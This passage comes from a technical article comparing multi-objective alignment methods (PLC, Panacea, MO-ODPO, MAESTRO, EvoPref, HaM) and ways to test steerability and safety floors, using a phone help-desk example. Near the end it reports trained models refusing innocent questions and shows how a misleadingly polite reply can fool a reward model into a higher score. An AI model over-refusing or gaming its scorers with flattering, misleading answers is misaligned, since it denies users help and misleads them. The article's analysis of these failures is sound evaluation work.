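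PLC uses reinforcement learning and estimates an advantage for every token and every quality, which is how much better or worse than expected that token makes the reply. If a token is bad for one quality but good for the others on balance, PLC shrinks the penalty. The penalty for quality *k* is multiplied by

$$m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{j\ne k} \frac{w_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_{-k}\|}\,A_j,$$

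where A_j is the advantage for quality *j*, w_j is its weight, and the denominator is the length of the list of weights without *k*. The constant τ sets how sharply PLC reacts to the other qualities' gains.

In the phone example, this could be dangerous because gains in politeness and expressiveness can override a loss in robustness. Response A includes "You may well be right about the warranty". Suppose a token in that sentence has an advantage of 2 for politeness, 1 for expressiveness and −1 for robustness, with equal weights. S is then 2.12, and at τ = 0.05, one of the values that worked best in the experiments, the robustness penalty all but disappears. The same would happen if the robustness advantage were −10, because the formula uses only the other qualities' gains. Giving robustness a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each wouldn't help, since S would stay the same.

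Tan, Li and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training approaches a good compromise and the possible gains run out. They prove this under certain assumptions, but acknowledge that the leniency could last a long time in practice and suggest phasing it out on a schedule. A developer could also exempt robustness from the leniency.

Their results show no sign that leniency sacrificed harmlessness. In a test with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the replies out of 10:

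| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Imitation with the scores written into the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |

A version of PLC without the leniency reached much lower rewards during training. The reward also depended heavily on τ, with no clear pattern. When the researchers trained for humour and helpfulness, the combined reward was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. Because the reward varied so much with τ, some of PLC's lead over other methods could be due to luck or careful tuning.

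Tan and colleagues report that, with all three goals, PLC kept high rewards on harmlessness, humour and helpfulness across several sets of weights and had the best overall score. Their chart rescales the scores to run from 0.1 to 1.1, which preserves the order of the methods but does not show whether the differences are large enough for a user to notice. The training also relied on automatic reward models, and the researchers warn that PLC's compromise can only be as good as those models.

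Humour, harmlessness and helpfulness are uneven substitutes for politeness, robustness and expressiveness. Humour covers part of expressiveness, although a moving condolence letter is expressive without being funny. Harmlessness overlaps with the part of robustness that concerns permissible content and, if Song and colleagues are right about what it involves, with politeness. Helpfulness covers some of the rest, but none of the three measures whether an answer stays correct when a user gets upset or insists on a mistake. Response A would probably do well on helpfulness and harmlessness, since it is kind, suggests a next step and contains nothing dangerous. To penalise it, a developer would need a reward model that accounts for the warranty's terms and training prompts in which customers argue about them.

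## Serving several scenarios with one model or several

A developer who runs a help desk, a comedy app and a consumer-advice line can train a separate model for each. This works for a short list of scenarios, but every new trade-off requires another training run. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports an experiment in which training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately for 11 trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness took about 102 GPU-hours, or roughly nine per trade-off.

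Developers can avoid these repeated runs by training one model that takes the desired trade-off as an input, or by training a varied collection of models and choosing among them later.

### Panacea: weights inside the model

Zhong and colleagues designed Panacea, an early single model of this kind. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. Panacea writes the correction to each parameter matrix W₀ as a product of three matrices:

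$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k,\; s\,w_1,\dots,s\,w_m).$$

The numbers on the diagonal of Σ set how strongly each learned direction affects the output. The first *k* (eight in the experiments) are ordinary trained values. The other *m* are the developer's weights, one for each quality, multiplied by a scaling factor *s* that training adjusts separately for each matrix. Switching from the help desk's weights to the comedy app's would weaken the politeness direction and strengthen the expressiveness direction throughout the model, without further training.

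For each batch of training data, Panacea draws random weights, inserts them into the matrices and uses the same weights to combine the losses for the different qualities. The scaling factor mattered a lot because the ordinary diagonal values were often between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.6 would overwhelm them. Every fixed factor that Zhong and colleagues tried gave a much worse Pareto front.

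With reinforcement learning on BeaverTails, a single 7-billion-parameter Llama model reached a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for merging two separately trained models. Its Pareto front was even better than that of 11 models each trained for one trade-off. With DPO, its hypervolume was only slightly higher than that of merging (0.322 against 0.319, on a different scale).

Zhong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ten styles at once, including humorous, creative, formal, pleasant and sycophantic. Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, against 0.01 for merging. These styles are close to politeness and expressiveness, but the scores measured how well the model predicted example responses in each style, so they don't show how users would rate its own replies. Separate controls for "pleasant" and "sycophantic" are appealing, but they help only if the pleasant examples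 don't contain flattery.

### MO-ODPO: weights in the prompt

It is simpler to tell the model the weights in words. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, do this with a method called MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces numbers that add up to 1, and round them to one decimal place.
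2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Have the current policy write two responses.
4. Score both responses with a separate reward model for each quality, and combine the scores using the weights. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights.
5. Label the response with the higher total as preferred and update the policy with the DPO loss.

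Suppose the policy writes responses A and B to the phone customer. Under the help desk's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A scores 6.9 and B scores 5.1, so A is preferred. Under weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, B is preferred, with 7.5 to A's 4.5. The model can learn both labels because they belong to different prompts here, whereas in a pooled dataset they would conflict.

The method also works without weighted sums. A developer could name the scenario in the prompt and rank the two responses by that scenario's rule, including any minimum scores. The model would then learn the named scenarios but would have no reliable way to serve a new one.

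Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts, for overall quality and factual consistency. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of three of the four alternatives. The fourth, merging specialist models trained with online DPO, scored higher on each individual quality but produced worse trade-offs between them.

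Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which hadn't supplied the training scores, was also used to compare 1,000 responses. To win, a method had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its competitors'. The comparison covered only weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in either order, so it doesn't show whether the settings in between work.

Those settings can fail if training samples the wrong mix of weights. On HH-RLHF, sampling mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summaries, a model trained with mostly balanced weights behaved much the same whatever weights it received. Gupta and colleagues avoided both failures by tuning the distribution for each dataset. They caution that weights in a prompt guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

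### MAESTRO: training on neglected trade-offs

Tuning the distribution by hand is awkward because developers don't know in advance which trade-offs will be hard to learn. An average over random weights can also hide a failure. Suppose 90% of the weights drawn in training resemble the help desk's and 10% resemble the comedy app's. An update that raises the help desk's score by one point and lowers the comedy app's by one increases the average by 0.8, so training favours it.

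*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, which changes the distribution during training. Write **J** for the policy's average scores on the qualities when it receives weights **w**. The aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w}))\big],$$

where α determines which weights the Dirichlet distribution tends to produce. In each round, MAESTRO tries the policy on a few prompts with different weights, shifts α towards the weights with the lowest total scores, and then trains the policy with reinforcement learning on weights from the new distribution. The prompt states the weights as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and describes each quality.

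The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. These results are averages over five runs on BeaverTails, with the training cost for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Lowest weighted score, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 |
| Merging models trained on mixed goals | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 |
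| Merging models trained on single goals | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 |
| Imitation with the scores written into the prompt | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 |

The last column gives each method's score at the tested weights where it performed worst. MAESTRO scores highest there, which fits its purpose. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, it matched or beat three fixed distributions over weights on both pairs of qualities. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

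Panacea has lower hypervolumes in this table than merging single-goal models does, the opposite of what Zhong and colleagues found. The MAESTRO team had to write its own version of Panacea, and it also reimplemented MO-ODPO. MO-ODPO's front stayed collapsed on Llama 2, which the team attributed to using a smaller model and training fewer parameters. A developer should therefore rerun any comparison on the model they intend to use.

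Searching for the lowest score can also pick out requests that are hard rather than ones the model handles badly. For the phone customer, the best available total is 9 if all the weight is on politeness but only 6 with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. MAESTRO would keep selecting the balanced weights even if the policy already gave the best possible reply for them. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this, but the developer would first have to know that score.

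On the summaries, MAESTRO was only slightly ahead in hypervolume, and a merging method had the better worst-case result across preference weights. The two reward models ranked pairs of responses almost independently of each other, which left little trade-off to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's Pareto front shrank to a single point. A developer who gets a short front should check how much the reward models disagree before concluding that the training is at fault.

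### EvoPref: a population of adapters

Developers don't always know which trade-offs they'll need. They can instead train a varied set of models, look at how each behaves and then choose. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, evolve LoRA adapters, the small corrections that LoRA adds to a frozen model. They start with 32 random adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and repeat these steps for 50 generations:

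1. Score every adapter on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using the same 256 prompts for the first two and a fixed set of 100 questions for honesty.
2. Sort the adapters into layers by dominance, as ParetoHqD does with training examples.
3. Within each layer, favour adapters whose scores lie far from their neighbours'. Guo and colleagues use a measure called crowding distance for this.
4. Make new adapters by adding random noise to the selected ones, and sometimes by averaging one with an adapter from an archive.

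The archive is a grid of 1,000 cells in score space, and each cell keeps at most one adapter. An adapter with a useful but unusual trade-off therefore stays in the archive even if the current population loses it. The final archives held 187 adapters on average, of which about 34% favoured helpfulness, 28% safety and 38% were balanced.

The main result concerns what Guo and colleagues call preference coverage, the share of 50 groups of prompts on which a method exceeds 60% accuracy. These are medians over 30 runs:

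| Method | Preference coverage | Replies that follow a near-identical template | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | – |
| ORPO, a variant of DPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | – |
| SMS-EMOA, another evolutionary method | 78.2% | 14.1% | 0.82 |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.84 |

Every method had 48 GPU-hours. EvoPref's coverage fell to 70.0% without crowding distance, the same as ORPO's, and to 71.2% without the archive. The gain therefore depended on preserving variety.

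DPO and ORPO each produced one model, however, while EvoPref produced many. An archive has a built-in advantage if it gets credit whenever any of its adapters does well on a group of prompts. A fairer comparison would be with a set of DPO models trained for different trade-offs, which the experiments didn't include. The theory doesn't add much support either. Guo and colleagues say their formula predicts coverage of about 80%, but the values they list give a lower bound of only 33%.

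Preference coverage doesn't measure coverage of the Pareto front or show whether a help desk could find an adapter with the balance it wants. Some adapters clearly differ in balance. One group scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and about 0.76 on harmlessness, while another scored about 0.72 on helpfulness and above 0.95 on harmlessness. But an adapter can enter the archive because it was scored on an easy batch of prompts, so the developer should retest the chosen one on new prompts.

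### HaM: training models to differ

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) use a method called HaM to train several policies at once. The policies share everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. The experiments usually used five of these layers, one for each policy.

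HaM first gives policy *k* a value between 0 and 1 on each quality, based on how probable the policy makes training responses that score well on that quality. With two policies and two qualities, *a* and *b*, it then maximises

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 - \min(a_1,a_2)\min(b_1,b_2).$$

This is the hypervolume calculation that gave responses A and B an area of 27 + 27 − 9 = 45. The first two terms reward good policies, and subtracting the overlap discourages similar ones. If the developer trained each policy separately on a weighted sum, two could end up nearly identical even with different weights.

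Mukherjee and colleagues trained OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters and plotted the results without giving hypervolumes. They compared HaM with weighted-sum training and with imitation with the scores in the prompt, using three setups for each combination of qualities. HaM's front dominated those of both alternatives in all three setups for harmlessness and humour, in only one for harmlessness and helpfulness, and in two for harmlessness, humour and helpfulness together.

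Each point in these plots shows one policy's average scores on one cluster of prompts, which makes the fronts hard to interpret. Even a single policy can produce a spread of points, because it may score well on harmlessness for questions about cooking and badly for those about weapons. However, separate plots for the five policies suggest they learned different trade-offs, and eight policies gave a better front than four.

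### Comparing cost, storage and coverage

The studies used different models, hardware and data, so the training costs below are only rough guides:

| Method | Training cost | What the developer stores | Available trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | About 20 GPU-hours in the MAESTRO comparison | One model | Any weights |
| MO-ODPO | About the same as one specialist model for each quality | One model | Any weights |
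| MAESTRO | About 9 GPU-hours | One model | Any weights |
| EvoPref | 48 GPU-hours | One base model and about 187 adapters | About 187 fixed choices |
| HaM | About the same as one weighted-sum run | One model with five final layers | Five fixed choices |

Storage is rarely the obstacle. An EvoPref adapter has about 6.8 million parameters, so 187 of them take up less than a fifth as much space as the base model. A final layer in the larger OPT model has about 200 million parameters, and using five instead of one makes the model roughly 12% bigger. HaM's computation grows faster than its storage, from 31 combinations with five policies to more than a million with 20, although Mukherjee and colleagues describe an approximation that avoids this growth.

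A model that accepts any weights may not follow them. A fixed adapter is easier to check because the developer can test it thoroughly and then leave it unchanged. A model that accepts weights needs to meet the same minimum standards at every setting an operator can choose. If the weights are ordinary text in the prompt, a customer might also be able to type in a different set. Panacea's design is safer in this respect because it puts the weights in the model's internal matrices, which users can't reach by typing.

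For the three scenarios in the phone example, separate adapters seem most sensible. They would take around 28 GPU-hours to train, at about nine each, and the consumer-advice line could keep its floor and priority order. A single model makes more sense for a supplier whose operators regularly ask for new trade-offs. A population suits a developer who can recognise a good balance but can't describe it beforehand.

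### Testing whether the trade-off changes as requested

The first thing to test is steerability, or how closely the model's behaviour follows a change in the request. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate two kinds of error. Miscalibration means changing the intended quality too much or too little. Side effects are changes in qualities that the user wanted to keep the same. Let **z**₀ be the starting scores, **z*** the requested scores and **ẑ** the scores of the result. Then

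$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{length of } (\mathbf{z}^*-\hat{\mathbf{z}}) \text{ along the request}}{\|\mathbf{z}^*-\mathbf{z}_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\text{length of } (\mathbf{z}^*-\hat{\mathbf{z}}) \text{ at right angles to it}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{z}}-\mathbf{z}_0\|}.$$

Suppose an assistant averages 5 for politeness, 7 for robustness and 4 for expressiveness. The operator asks for a politeness of 8 and no other change, but the new averages are 7, 5 and 5. Politeness rose by two of the three points requested, so miscalibration is 1/3. The unwanted changes were −2 in robustness and +1 in expressiveness, with a combined length of √5, or 2.24. The whole change, (2, −2, 1), has a length of 3, so the side-effect score is 2.24/3, or 0.75. Someone who measured only politeness would judge the adjustment fairly successful and miss the drop in robustness.

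Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that a judge's errors couldn't distort the results. They sampled requests evenly because ordinary chat data contains many requests for "more formal and longer" but few for "more formal but shorter". Larger models changed the requested attributes more accurately, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But even the best Llama model had a median side-effect score of 0.718.

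Rewording the instructions didn't help much, even when they told the model not to change anything else. Picking the best of many attempts did help, but it took a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning worked nearly as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained. If the same is true of politeness, telling a model to be "kinder but just as firm" may not be enough, so developers should test that combination directly.

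Weights need a slightly different test because they express priorities rather than target scores. They add up to 1, so if an operator raises the weight on politeness, the other weights must fall. Some loss in the other qualities may therefore be what the operator wants. The developer can decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then change one weight in small steps and check that the intended quality rises.

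The change can be abrupt, though. If expressiveness has little weight, an exact weighted-sum policy switches from A to B as soon as robustness outweighs politeness, so moving the weight slightly past that point would produce a very different assistant.

### Testing floors and scenario recognition

A floor needs testing with users who pressure the model to go below it. The developer can repeat the robustness test, with its varied moods and false claims, at every setting that operators may choose. The developer should then report the share of replies that fall below the floor at the worst setting.

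A developer needs to sample many replies to establish that failures are rare. If none of 300 independently sampled replies falls below the floor, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for such prompts is under 1%. At that rate, a help desk that receives 10,000 warranty questions a month could still give nearly 100 misleading answers.

None of the five methods has to recognise the scenario, because the developer supplies the weights or picks the model. A company that runs one assistant for everything would need another component to recognise the scenario, and that component will make mistakes. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 messages come from help desk customers and 100 from people who want comedy, and a classifier labels 95% of each group's messages correctly. It sends 45 help desk messages and 95 comedy messages to the comedy setting, so nearly a third of the messages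 answered in that setting come from help desk customers.

A customer who writes "The pavement won" about a broken phone might well be among them. The developer should test such messages and count each kind of mistake separately, since a plain answer in the comedy app does less harm than D's joke at the help desk. The simplest remedy is to let the product determine the scenario, so that a message sent through the help desk always gets the help desk's setting. Where that's impossible, a robustness floor in every scenario limits the damage.

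### When hypervolume rises and the tests fail

The main results for all five methods come from automatic scorers, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation. People who didn't help produce the training scores should therefore compare replies without knowing which model or setting produced them. The clinicians in the therapy study often disagreed about which reply was better, so narrow questions may work best, such as "Would this reply lead the customer to expect a free repair?"

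Even a second automatic scorer can expose a serious problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored its responses using reward models not used in training. MAESTRO's front remained the best, but the front for imitation with the scores in the prompt collapsed. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals good scores, while the new one penalised them. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, whose questions are harmful enough that refusing is usually right.

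A similar mistake could affect the phone assistant. Suppose one model gives response C at the help desk setting and response B at the consumer-advice setting. On politeness and robustness, the two responses cover an area of 25 + 27 − 15 = 37. Further training then replaces C with A. If the robustness reward model detects outright falsehoods but not hints, it might give A a 7 instead of a 3. The measured hypervolume then rises to 63 + 27 − 21 = 69, and the help desk appears to have improved on both qualities.

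Someone who knows the warranty would see that robustness has fallen from 5 to 3, below the supplier's floor of 4. The request for more politeness had a side effect that appeared as a gain in the training scores. Correcting A's score would reduce the hypervolume to 45, which is still higher than the original 37 because hypervolume doesn't account for floors.
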